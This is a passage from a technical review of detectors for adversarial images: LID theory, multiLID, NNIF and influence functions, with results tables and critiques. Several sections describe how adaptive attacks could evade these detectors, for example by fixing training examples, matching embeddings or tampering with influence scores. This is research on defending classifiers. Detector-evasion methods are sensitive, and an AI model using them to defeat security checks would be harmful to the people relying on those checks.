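The AUC went up in the four cases where the attack targeted the merged representation. When an attack designed to avoid a detector becomes easier to detect, it has probably gone wrong, as Ma and colleagues' attack did. This attack also follows the distances to the current neighbours. The attacker draws a different reference batch from the defender's, which was meant to avoid misleading gradients, but the neighbours within the attacker's batch can still change from one step to the next. The attack also computes LID with k = 20, whereas the CLIP detectors use k = 100. The high figures in the table are therefore upper limits on how well the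 detector would do against a better attack.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a gap between clean and adversarial inputs. Suppose clean embeddings lie within α of a surface and adversarial embeddings lie more than 3α from it. Then an adversarial embedding is, on average, farther from a random clean embedding than another clean embedding is. Their derivation assumes an attacker who pushes the embeddings as far as possible from the clean distribution, so it does not cover one who tries to place them among the embeddings of real images.

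Their own experiments suggest that such an attacker can make detection much less reliable. When attacks on the image embedding also tried to lower the average distance to the nearest neighbours, rather than LID, the AUC of a detector using that distance fell from above 96% to between 51% and 74% on all four models and both collections. The attacks still changed the image by at most 8/255.

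## Later work on local intrinsic dimensionality: theory and the multiLID detector

Ma and colleagues argued informally that adversarial inputs should have a high LID, but this doesn't always hold for high-confidence examples. To find a firmer link between adversarial inputs and LID, some researchers proved how far a point must move before its neighbours change, and others proved how the move affects the point's own LID. Another group used more of the information in the same neighbour distances to build multiLID, a detector that scored 100% in all its main tests.

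### How far a point must move to change its neighbours

*The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2016) studies the simplest neighbour-based classifier, which gives an input the label of its nearest training example. An attacker can fool it by choosing a training example of the wrong class and moving the input straight towards it until that example is the nearest. The paper analyses what fraction of the distance to that example the input has to cover.

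A higher LID makes a point's nearest neighbour easier to change, because the nearest neighbour lies at about (1/k)^(1/LID) times the distance of the kth. For k = 100, this ratio is 10% at an LID of 2 and 91% at an LID of 50. In the second case, a short step towards any of the 100 neighbours can make that neighbour the nearest.

Amsaleg and colleagues proved that moving the input by any fraction slightly above

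1 − (2k)^(−2/LID)

is enough to turn its kth neighbour into its nearest, provided the fraction is below one half. For k = 100, the formula gives 41% at an LID of 20, 19% at 50 and 10% at 100, and it approaches zero as LID grows. The proof assumes Euclidean distance and an LID that changes smoothly from point to point near the input. It holds only in the limit of unlimited data, and "nearest" has a statistical meaning: on average, a sample has at most one point as close to the moved input as the target is. The researchers warn that the theorem does not cover every test point in a fixed dataset.

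A larger sample also helps the attacker. The kth neighbour lies closer, so the step's absolute size shrinks towards zero, while the fraction settles at a level set by k and LID. In simulations with 10,000 to a billion normally distributed points, the fraction fell as the dimension rose and as the sample grew. In a collection of a billion image descriptors, only 22 of 10,000 queries needed a larger step than the formula gives. The formula fitted ImageNet and CIFAR-10 features less well because those datasets are much smaller, but the required step still fell as LID rose.

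*High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2020) extended the analysis to search systems, which return the stored objects most similar to a query. Whether the query is moved towards a target or away from it, the required change again shrinks as intrinsic dimensionality rises.

Furon, a co-author of both papers, later found that the 2020 theorem was too strong. Under that theorem, an attacker is sure to succeed by moving a point slightly more than 1 − (k_t/k_x)^(1/LID) of the way, where k_x is the point's current rank among the neighbours and k_t is the rank the attacker wants. In *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (2020), Furon showed that the required fraction varies between neighbourhoods even with unlimited data, and derived its distribution. At an LID of 20, the theorem's formula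 gives 21% for bringing the 100th neighbour to first place. Under Furon's distribution, a step of that size succeeds only about 37% of the time, and a step of 30% about 92% of the time. The distribution closely matched measurements on six datasets, four of them with a billion points, but fitted badly where the neighbours seemed to come from two groups, such as near-copies of a picture and unrelated pictures.

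This is a problem for any detector that relies on neighbours, including DkNN and the LID detector. Furon often measured an LID above 30 for CIFAR and ImageNet features, and at those values the formula gives a step of 14% or less for the same change of rank. The attacker still has to find an image whose representation is in the right place, and Furon notes that such an image may not exist.

These theorems connect the LID of a clean input with how easy that input is to attack, but they don't show that the moved input will look unusual. The smoothness assumption even works against a detector, because it means that points very close to the input have nearly the same LID, and with unlimited data the moved input is one of those points.

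### What a change does to a point's own LID

Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, took up the question that matters for detection. They consider an original input a, its altered version b, and another clean example c. Let s be the distance from a to b, which is the size of the change, and let y be the distance from b to c, with s smaller than y. F(r) is the share of the data within a distance r of b. For a large enough dataset, they proved that

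ln(F(y) / F(s)) / ln(y/s + η) ≤ LID(b) ≤ ln(F(y) / F(s)) / ln(y/s − η),

where η is a small positive number. The proof again assumes that LID varies smoothly, this time near b.

As η shrinks, both bounds approach ln(F(y) / F(s)) / ln(y/s), the formula for finding a dimension from two balls, here centred on b with radii s and y. Weerasinghe and colleagues reason that a larger change brings y/s closer to 1, which shrinks the denominator and raises the bounds. They conclude that this justifies using LID to detect adversarial changes. But the numerator also depends on s, because a wider ball around b usually contains more data.

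Suppose 40 points lie within y = 2 of b, and 10 of them lie within s = 1. The formula gives an LID of 2. Suppose the attacker then makes a larger change, s = 1.6, and there are still 40 points within 2. If only 10 of them lie within 1.6, b has landed in an emptier region and the formula gives 6.2. If 26 lie within 1.6, b is among the data much as before and the formula gives 1.9. The theorem is true in both cases, so the size of the change alone doesn't determine the LID. An attacker who steers an image towards real images of the wrong class is aiming for the second case.

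Weerasinghe and colleagues took 50 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and moved each image in the direction given by a gradient attack. The estimated LID rose with the size of the move. On average, only 5.56% of the moves on MNIST and 0.65% on CIFAR-10 went towards the clean reference example, so the experiment barely tested attacks that approach real data. It also compared raw images rather than hidden representations, and some changes were 2.5 times the distance from the original to the reference example. Attacks on test images are usually far smaller, and the bounds are numerically unstable when the change is close to zero.

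Theory better supports the idea that attacks move inputs off the surface on which natural data lie. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* proves that two-layer networks become more vulnerable to changes that leave this surface when the data's intrinsic dimension is lower than the input's. This helps explain why such attacks exist, but not where the altered inputs end up in the hidden layers of a deep network.

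Even a real rise in LID may be too small to detect. An estimate from k neighbours has a standard deviation of about LID/√k, which is 22% of the LID for k = 20. For an image with an LID of 20, about a third of estimates will fall below 15.5 or above 24.5. Clean images also differ in their true LID, which makes it harder to separate adversarial images from them. The bounds are thus compatible with the experiment by Athalye and colleagues, in which the LID detector accepted 97% of adversarial images.

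### Keeping every neighbour's distance

Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper (2022), in *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection*, argued that the averaging in the LID estimate discards useful information, because neighbourhoods with very different shapes can have the same LID. Their detector, multiLID, keeps each value −ln(r_i / r_k) as a separate feature. Here are two invented neighbourhoods with k = 4:

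| Distances, divided by the fourth | LID | multiLID features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 1 | 1.7 | 1.386, 0.693, 0.288, 0 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.463, 1 | 1.7 | 0.799, 0.799, 0.770, 0 |

In the first neighbourhood, the distances increase in even steps. In the second, three neighbours are about equally far away and the fourth is more than twice as far. LID cannot distinguish the two neighbourhoods, but a classifier given the individual features can. With 8 layers and k = 10, LID produces 8 numbers per image and multiLID produces 80, although the last feature at each layer is always zero.

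Lorenz and colleagues also chose the layers more carefully, taking the last activation in each block of a residual network. They replaced logistic regression with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and can learn rules that involve several features at once.

Lorenz and colleagues tested multiLID on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a Wide ResNet 28-10 and a VGG-16, and on ImageNet with a Wide ResNet 50-2. The attacks were FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool, CW and AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a standard series of four attacks that includes two variants of PGD. DeepFool and CW used the L2 norm, and the others had an L∞ budget of 8/255. For each attack, they trained a separate detector on 1,600 clean and 1,600 attacked images and tested it on 400 others. They kept Ma and colleagues' batch size of 100 images and used k = 20 nearest neighbours.

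multiLID had an AUC of 100% in all 30 combinations of attack, network and dataset. It also had a perfect F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The table below gives the AUC of ordinary LID on the three Wide ResNets, using the same layers.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.5% | 100.0% | 89.1% |
| BIM | 96.9% | 98.2% | 100.0% |
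| PGD | 99.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| AutoAttack | 96.7% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| DeepFool | 94.7% | 60.7% | 60.3% |
| CW | 91.2% | 56.3% | 62.0% |

MultiLID improves on LID most against DeepFool and CW on the two larger datasets, where LID is close to guessing. Most of the gain comes from using separate features, which gave an AUC of at least 99.8% in every test, even with logistic regression. In a comparison on CIFAR-10 with PGD, choosing better layers raised LID's AUC from 73.79% to 93.02%, while using separate features at the original layers raised it to 100%.

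Scores this uniform suggest that the task was easy. Each detector had to recognise one attack, with fixed settings, on one network. The training data also lacked the noisy images that Ma and colleagues had included to keep their detector from flagging harmless changes. If an altered image's batch still contains its unaltered original, as in Ma and colleagues' algorithm, multiLID can also record the distance to that original as a separate feature. That distance may not explain the scores, though, because in the FGSM example that Lorenz and colleagues plotted, the clean images were the ones with unusually close nearest neighbours.

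### Attacks that the detector has not seen

Lorenz and colleagues also trained multiLID on one attack and tested it on each of the others. These are the accuracies on ImageNet, where guessing gives 50%:

| Trained on | FGSM | BIM | PGD | AutoAttack | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | – | 57.9% | 58.7% | 40.9% | 50.4% | 50.5% |
| BIM | 49.6% | – | 99.6% | 97.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
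| PGD | 49.6% | 97.9% | – | 99.4% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| AutoAttack | 50.0% | 85.7% | 95.4% | – | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| DeepFool | 55.8% | 51.9% | 50.6% | 38.4% | – | 89.4% |
| CW | 55.8% | 53.2% | 52.6% | 35.8% | 86.4% | – |

Detectors transfer well among BIM, PGD and AutoAttack, and between the two minimal-change attacks, DeepFool and CW. For nearly all other pairs of attacks, transfer is close to guessing or worse.

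Accuracy understates how well some of these detectors separate adversarial images from clean ones. The detector trained on CW scored every BIM image on ImageNet as more suspicious than every clean image, an AUC of 100%, but its threshold was in the wrong place. A defender could fix that by resetting the threshold on clean images. Resetting the threshold would not help the detector trained on DeepFool, whose AUC against AutoAttack was 27.8%.

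On unseen attacks, multiLID also loses almost all its advantage over LID. Averaged over the 30 pairs of training and test attacks, LID with a random forest was 77.1% accurate on the CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet, and multiLID was 77.9%. On ImageNet, the averages were 60.9% and 61.8%. The extra features therefore seem to capture mostly details specific to the training attack.

Lorenz and colleagues did not test multiLID against an adaptive attacker. All six of their attacks target the classifier and ignore the detector. They write that they do not claim to have solved the problem, and that a real deployment would need tests against attackers who disguise their changes. Such an attacker would face two obstacles. An image's nearest neighbours can change suddenly as the image is altered, which stalled Ma and colleagues' adaptive attack, and multiLID's random forest has no gradient to follow. But the attacker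 could avoid both by making the image's representations resemble those of natural images at every layer, as Kaya and colleagues' attack did. If this worked, the image would have ordinary neighbour distances, and therefore ordinary multiLID features.

### Generated images and newer detectors

Lorenz, Durall and Keuper (2023), in *Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, used multiLID to recognise images made by diffusion models, which work by removing noise step by step. According to *GLID* (2026), a paper on detecting forged faces, they later retracted their multiLID work on generated images, so the results deserve little weight.

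The method passed each image through a ResNet18 with random, untrained weights and computed 80 features from 8 layers with k = 10. A random forest then learned to separate real from generated images, with 1,600 training images per class in most experiments. On bedroom images from seven generators, Lorenz and colleagues reported 100% accuracy for each generator, compared with an average of 98% for F3-Net, the best competing method. They also reported 100% accuracy at identifying which generator had made an image, compared with 94% for F3-Net.

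A detector trained on images from one generator did badly on images from the others, and the method could not reliably tell diffusion models from GANs, an older type of generator. It worked on blurred or compressed images only if the training data included such images. A perfect score from an untrained network suggests that the real and generated images may have differed in some simple way, such as their compression.

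Newer work uses intrinsic dimension to detect AI-generated images. *GLID* measures LID within a single image, among the representations of its parts, so it needs no reference batch and no training on generated images. The layer with the clearest signal depends on the type of generator, so *GLID* recommends reading several layers. *Intermediate Representations are Strong AI-Generated Image Detectors* (2026) also points to layers before the last. In the vision models DINOv2 and CLIP, intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle layers, where real and generated images also differ most.

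*GradID* (2025) uses gradients instead of hidden representations to detect adversarial examples. It builds on earlier findings that adversarial inputs produce larger gradients and lie in sharper, narrower valleys of the network's error than natural inputs do. The paper describes Ma and colleagues' detector as strong against white-box attacks, which is hard to reconcile with the detector's failure on high-confidence examples. In speech recognition, *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* compares LID under adversarial and harmless disturbances of equal strength, a control that the multiLID experiments lacked.

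## Neighbours compared with influential training examples: the NNIF detector

The detectors described so far look for unusual patterns in the labels or distances of an input's neighbours. NNIF (nearest neighbour influence functions) also considers which training examples most influenced the network's prediction. Cohen and colleagues expected these examples to be near neighbours of a clean image and to lie much farther from an adversarial one. NNIF beat DkNN, LID and the Mahalanobis detector in most of the team's tests. Cohen and colleagues also attacked NNIF and concluded that it was robust, but their attack pulled images towards the wrong training examples.

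### What a training example contributes

Influence functions come from statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017) adapted them to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test image (the error that training tries to reduce) would change if one example had been missing from the training set. It uses the already trained network, because retraining without each example in turn would be far too slow.

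Suppose the training procedure gave an example z slightly more weight. The network's parameters would then shift in the direction −H⁻¹∇L(z). Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the parameters (not the pixels, as in an attack). H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it captures how strongly the other examples resist the shift. Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on the test image gives the influence of z on that image:

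I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Removing z from a training set of n examples is the same as changing its weight by −1/n, so the test loss changes by about −I/n. Removing z therefore raises the loss if I is negative, which makes z a helpful example, and lowers it if I is positive, which makes z harmful.

For example, a model with a single parameter θ could predict θ every time, with half the squared error as its loss. After it trains on 100 numbers that average 3, θ = 3 and H = 1. For a test value of 5, the gradient of the loss is 3 − 5 = −2.

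| Training example | Its gradient | I | Estimated change in test loss if removed | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −5 | −10 | +0.100 | +0.102 |
| 5 | −2 | −4 | +0.040 | +0.041 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | −0.040 | −0.040 |

The estimates are accurate, and the most helpful example is not the nearest one. The training value 8 helps more than 5, which matches the test value exactly, because the model fits 8 badly and 8 therefore has more effect on θ. Koh and Liang point out that in classifiers, too, examples with a high training loss have more influence and outliers can dominate. When they trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, many of the harmful examples for a test image of a 7 were also 7s. Helpful examples are therefore not always near neighbours, and experiments are needed to find out how often they coincide.

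### Estimating the score in a large network

The NNIF experiments used ResNet-34s, which have about 21 million parameters. The Hessian of such a network has more than 400 trillion entries, too many to store or invert. Koh and Liang avoid building it. For each test image, they approximate the vector s = H⁻¹∇L(z_test) once, then multiply s by the gradient of each training example.

One way to find s is to start with v = ∇L(z_test) and repeat the step

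s_new = v + s_old − H·s_old,

estimating the product H·s_old from one random training example at a time. In one dimension with H = 0.5 and v = 1, the steps give 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching the correct answer of 1/0.5 = 2. On MNIST with a simple linear classifier, 10 runs of 5,000 steps gave estimates that closely matched the effects of retraining.

The theory assumes that the loss is strictly convex, like a bowl, and that training has reached the bottom. Neural networks usually meet neither assumption. If H is −0.1 in some direction, the steps above give 1, 2.1, 3.31 and so on, growing without limit. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant to H. A constant of 0.2 makes the steps settle at 10, and 0.3 makes them settle at 5, so the influence score depends partly on a number the user picks.

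### The procedure

NNIF handles an input as follows:

1. The network labels the input. Nobody knows the true label at this point, so NNIF computes the loss for the predicted one.
2. It estimates the influence of every training example on that loss, and keeps the M most helpful and the M most harmful.
3. It sorts the training examples by their L2 distance from the input in the embedding, and looks up the rank and the distance of each of the 2M selected examples. The nearest training example has rank 1.
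4. It passes these 4M numbers to a logistic regression that has learned from clean and adversarial images. NNIF can also repeat step 3 at every other layer and use all the resulting numbers together.

In this invented example, M is 3 and the network labels both images "dog".

| Image | Labels of its 25 nearest neighbours | Ranks of the 3 most helpful examples | Their distances |
|---|---|---|---|
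| Clean dog | 25 dogs | 4, 11, 60 | 1.2, 1.5, 2.1 |
| Altered cat | 25 dogs | 900, 2,300, 3,800 | 6.4, 7.0, 7.7 |

The altered cat image has moved so far into the dog region that its neighbours are all labelled "dog", and a label vote at this layer would not flag it. NNIF still would, because the training examples that best support the "dog" prediction are far from the image.

Cohen and colleagues do not derive this pattern. They cite research showing that a vote among an input's nearest neighbours in the embedding usually agrees with the network's prediction, and they plot one CIFAR-10 image and its altered copy, each with 25 nearest neighbours and 25 helpful training examples. Their other evidence is the detector's performance.

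### The comparison with three other detectors

Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on 49,000 images from each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The networks correctly classified 92.08%, 67.99% and 94.59% of clean test images, respectively. For each attack, the researchers trained a separate detector on up to 1,000 validation images and their altered copies, and tested it on new images altered by the same attack. The attackers did not know about the detector.

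To include DkNN in the comparison, they trained a logistic regression on its p-values. They used only the embedding, because this version did very poorly with all layers. They also chose a much larger k than Papernot and McDaniel's 75, around 4,900 on CIFAR-10, which is about the number of training images in a class. The other three detectors used every layer. The table gives the AUC.

| Dataset | Attack | DkNN | LID | Mahalanobis | NNIF |
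|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 87.81% | 98.18% | 99.80% | 99.96% |
| CIFAR-10 | JSMA | 95.37% | 95.74% | 99.56% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 95.82% | 95.80% | 97.49% | 99.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | CW | 96.88% | 97.82% | 96.48% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 86.83% | 93.24% | 94.74% | 98.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | EAD | 85.20% | 83.46% | 89.41% | 95.09% |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM | 93.65% | 92.33% | 99.87% | 99.96% |
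| CIFAR-100 | JSMA | 83.46% | 78.63% | 96.44% | 97.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | DeepFool | 76.71% | 51.61% | 62.05% | 77.17% |
| CIFAR-100 | CW | 93.77% | 67.83% | 74.43% | 96.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 73.78% | 73.71% | 78.53% | 96.60% |
| CIFAR-100 | EAD | 78.42% | 51.11% | 62.93% | 74.86% |
| SVHN | FGSM | 85.24% | 99.92% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| SVHN | JSMA | 94.61% | 97.06% | 99.91% | 99.76% |
| SVHN | DeepFool | 91.13% | 93.90% | 97.92% | 99.06% |
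| SVHN | CW | 95.15% | 95.82% | 99.18% | 99.59% |
| SVHN | PGD | 79.07% | 80.12% | 94.47% | 96.18% |
| SVHN | EAD | 84.77% | 87.86% | 95.77% | 97.40% |

NNIF had the highest AUC in 14 of the 18 comparisons and tied for the highest in one. Its largest lead over the next-best detector was 18 points, for PGD attacks on CIFAR-100. Many of its other leads were small because the Mahalanobis detector was already close to 100%.

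The weakest results are for DeepFool and EAD on CIFAR-100. LID was barely better than guessing on both. NNIF reached an AUC of 77.17% on DeepFool, half a percentage point above DkNN, but did worse than DkNN on EAD. A detector with an AUC of 77% would typically catch only about 10% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

Some of this weakness may come from overfitting, because NNIF gives its logistic regression many features and few images. With only the embedding, NNIF scored 84.20% against DeepFool on CIFAR-100, seven points more than with all layers. For EAD on CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues set M to 500, which makes 2,000 features per layer. They kept only the 937 of 1,000 validation images that the network classified correctly, so the regression had at most 1,874 images to learn from.

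### Which features carry the signal

Cohen and colleagues also trained the detector on each kind of feature separately, using the embedding of the CIFAR-10 network. These are the AUCs:

| Features | FGSM | JSMA | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances to helpful examples | 84.19% | 97.41% | 99.79% | 97.27% |
| Ranks of helpful examples | 64.85% | 85.27% | 98.27% | 81.91% |
| Distances to harmful examples | 78.99% | 83.23% | 82.11% | 89.97% |
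| Ranks of harmful examples | 51.40% | 51.93% | 66.14% | 53.14% |
| All four | 87.75% | 97.67% | 99.82% | 99.05% |

Nearly all of the detector's performance comes from the distances to helpful examples. Against DeepFool, these distances alone reach 99.79%, and the other three kinds of feature add 0.03 points. The ranks of harmful examples are almost useless, because the most harmful examples nearly always belong to another class and lie far from both clean and adversarial images.

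NNIF is based on the idea that helpful training examples are near neighbours of clean images but not of adversarial ones. The helpful examples' ranks are the most direct test of it, and they support it strongly for DeepFool, moderately for JSMA and CW, and only weakly for FGSM.

Cohen and colleagues do not report a control that would show whether NNIF needs the influence scores. Such a control could measure the distance to M random training examples of the predicted class, or to the M nearest ones. This matters because the helpful examples may be much the same for many inputs. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 99.75% of its training images correctly, so it had a low loss on most of them, and the few it fitted badly could make up most of the helpful examples for every image in a class. In that case NNIF would mostly measure how far an input lies from the badly fitted examples of its predicted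 class.

### Trained on FGSM, tested on other attacks

To test whether the detectors transfer to unseen attacks, Cohen and colleagues trained each one on FGSM alone and tested it on the other five attacks. The table gives NNIF's AUC for the embedding, from the main paper, and for all layers, from the supplement.

| Dataset | Layers | JSMA | DeepFool | CW | PGD | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
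| CIFAR-10 | Embedding | 94.81% | 97.98% | 98.98% | 93.94% | 86.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | All | 92.76% | 79.84% | 84.44% | 81.66% | 70.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | Embedding | 80.76% | 78.82% | 93.16% | 81.87% | 70.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | All | 89.52% | 64.33% | 86.43% | 85.79% | 63.64% |
| SVHN | Embedding | 97.91% | 95.79% | 98.16% | 89.80% | 91.99% |
| SVHN | All | 92.45% | 80.14% | 83.20% | 75.74% | 75.52% |

With only the embedding, NNIF transferred better than the other three detectors to every attack except JSMA. With all layers, it transferred worse than DkNN to all five attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The main comparison uses all layers, so NNIF's best main results come from the version that is usually the worse choice against an attack the defender has not seen. The embedding-only version is weaker on FGSM, with an AUC of 87.75% on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.96% using all layers.

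### The adaptive attack and why it is weak evidence

Cohen and colleagues then attacked NNIF with knowledge of its method and its training data, but not of the logistic regression's parameters. They followed the approach that Carlini and Wagner had used against the kernel-density detector, adding a penalty to the CW objective. Their attack looks for an image x′ that minimises

‖x − x′‖² + c · (ℓ_cw(x′) + sum over i of ‖φ(x′) − φ(h_i)‖₁),

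where ℓ_cw pushes the network towards a wrong answer, φ is the embedding, and h_1, h_2 and so on are the most helpful training examples of the original image x. They used 50 helpful examples for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 5 for CIFAR-100. They measured accuracy, the share of clean and adversarial images that the detector sorts correctly, for which guessing gives 50%.

On CIFAR-10, NNIF's accuracy fell from 91.95% against ordinary CW to 90.81% against the adaptive attack, and the NNIF paper concludes that the detector is robust to an attacker who knows about it. The supplement gives the results for all three datasets.

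| Dataset | CW fails to fool the network | Adaptive attack fails to fool the network | NNIF accuracy, CW | NNIF accuracy, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.54% | 13.69% | 91.95% | 90.81% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.10% | 0.90% | 85.42% | 91.15% |
| SVHN | 4.31% | 54.04% | 94.65% | 75.21% |

The main flaw is that the penalty targets the wrong examples. Suppose the attacker starts with a picture of a cat and wants the network to classify it as a dog. The helpful examples of the original picture are mostly cats, so the penalty pulls the altered picture towards cats while the rest of the objective pushes it towards dogs. The detector, however, measures the distance to the examples that are helpful for "dog", and the attack has no term designed to reduce that distance.

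The failure rates are consistent with such a conflict. On SVHN, the penalty raised the share of images that did not fool the network from 4% to 54%. On CIFAR-100, the attack made detection easier, which in earlier cases was a sign of a badly designed attack. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because the attack lowers distances while the detector also uses ranks. Removing the ranks lowered the detector's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 74.09% to 65.48%.

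Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes write that the penalty in their attack should, in theory, apply to the neighbours of the altered image, but they considered it infeasible to differentiate through a neighbour search. An attacker does not need to do this. Sitawarin and Wagner had already attacked DkNN by fixing a set of training examples, moving the image towards them and updating the set every few steps. The same method would work on NNIF's distances, which are smooth functions of the image once the helpful examples are fixed. The attacker would have to recompute the influence scores at each update, which is slow but possible.

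The test also covered only the embedding and only the features for helpful examples. No adaptive test covered the version with all layers, which produced the main results, or varied the attack confidence κ. Raising κ was enough to defeat LID even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector.

A feature adversary might do even better. It gives an altered cat image nearly the same embedding as a real dog image, and so nearly the same distances to every training example at that layer. The final layer's gradient depends only on the embedding and the label, so that part of the influence score would also match the dog's. The gradients for earlier layers could still differ and change which examples count as helpful, and NNIF could use only this difference to detect the attack at the embedding. Nobody appears to have tested this.

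*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) recommends treating a defence as a theorem and its evaluation as the proof. It notes that stronger attacks later broke most published defences. By this standard, testing a defence with a single attack whose penalty is misdirected gives very little evidence that the defence is robust.

### The lack of an independent test

Nobody seems to have tested NNIF for images against a stronger adaptive attack or independently repeated the original experiments. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, the review that re-tested LID, did not include NNIF among its eight detectors.

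Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis*, include NNIF in a comparison of seven detectors, but its scores on CIFAR-10 are the same as those in the NNIF paper. They kept the original settings because retraining NNIF takes so long, and they left its results blank for AutoAttack and for PGD with a budget of 8/255. They did run LID again, and its AUC against PGD on CIFAR-10 was 72.91%, compared with 93.24% in the NNIF paper. Both experiments used the same kind of network, so a gap this large makes the lack of a second measurement for NNIF more serious.

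Wang and colleagues propose a small neural network that processes the outputs of five layers in sequence. It reached 94.52% against DeepFool on CIFAR-100, compared with 77.17% for NNIF, and needs less than 5 milliseconds per image. They trained it separately on each attack, as Cohen and colleagues did with NNIF.

### The cost of a query

For each new image, NNIF needs one approximate solution for s and then one gradient product for every training example. Computing these 49,000 gradients takes about as much work as a full pass through the training set. Storing them in advance would take about 4 terabytes for a ResNet-34 at ordinary precision. DkNN and LID need only one run of the network and a neighbour search per image.

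This was too slow even for the experiments, so for the test images Cohen and colleagues computed influence scores for only a random 10,000 of the 49,000 training examples, which they call a coarse approximation. They did not use this shortcut when training the detector, so the features have slightly different meanings in the two stages. The 200 most helpful examples out of 10,000 correspond roughly to the top 980 out of 49,000, so the examples listed for test images are less helpful on average. This may shift the scores of clean and adversarial images together, which would hardly affect the AUC but could make a threshold chosen on the validation images too high or too low.

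The NNIF paper says the detector needs to be much faster before anyone can deploy it. It suggests storing each training example's typical influence on each class, so that a detector could average the stored values over an input's neighbours instead of computing new scores. The paper does not test this.

### How reliable influence scores are in deep networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, checked influence scores for the 40 training examples with the most influence on a test image. They removed these examples one at a time, continued the training, and compared the estimated order of influence with the order found by retraining. They measured the match by rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The results below are for networks trained with weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters that the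 NNIF networks also used.

| Network and dataset | Test image with the highest loss | Test image with the median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The small network has 2,600 parameters. The NNIF experiments used a ResNet-34, which lies between the other two in depth. They also excluded clean images that the network had misclassified, so most of the remaining clean images had a low loss, and the estimates seem to be worse for such images. Basu and colleagues found much poorer correlations with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, and the correlations on ImageNet were below 0.15. NNIF's weakest results are also on CIFAR-100, but the other detectors performed poorly there too, so poor influence scores may not be the reason.

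Later papers disagree about what these low correlations mean. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that the scores closely match the effect of dropping an example while keeping the parameters and the other predictions close to those of the trained network, which differs from the effect of retraining without it. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes the comparison with retraining as "not broken, just noisy", because removing one example usually changes a network less than random variation between training runs does. *Under the Influence* (2026) still gives theoretical reasons for doubt, since a neural network's loss often curves downward in some directions and training rarely runs to convergence.

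NNIF can work even if its scores do not predict the effect of retraining, as long as the examples it selects lie at different distances from clean images than from adversarial ones. But errors in the scores weaken the claim that it works by finding the examples responsible for the prediction. They may also make the detector less stable. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) trained 20 models on the same data and found that individual influence scores varied a lot between them. A defender who retrains the classifier will therefore probably need to retrain NNIF too.

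Attackers can also change the scores. In the formula for I, only the gradient for the test image depends on that image. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) calculates how a small change to the image shifts this gradient, and shows for a simple network that the shift's effect grows with the number of pixels. An attacker could therefore move the image towards the helpful examples and also change which examples count as helpful. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) shows that an adversary can systematically tamper with influence scores for simple classifiers built on ResNet embeddings. Neither paper includes an attack on NNIF. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes influence functions as a useful diagnostic that does not certify robustness.

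### Influence without the neighbour search

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) use influence to detect unusual inputs without measuring distances between hidden representations. They argue that an attacker can make hidden representations look normal, so a detector should use some other signal.

Their method makes many copies of the network, each with small random changes to the trained parameters. It records each copy's loss on the new input, again using the predicted label, and does the same for a small set of trusted examples. If the network handles two inputs in the same way, their losses should rise and fall together across the copies. The method flags an input whose losses correlate weakly with those of the trusted examples. It needs neither the Hessian nor the original training data.

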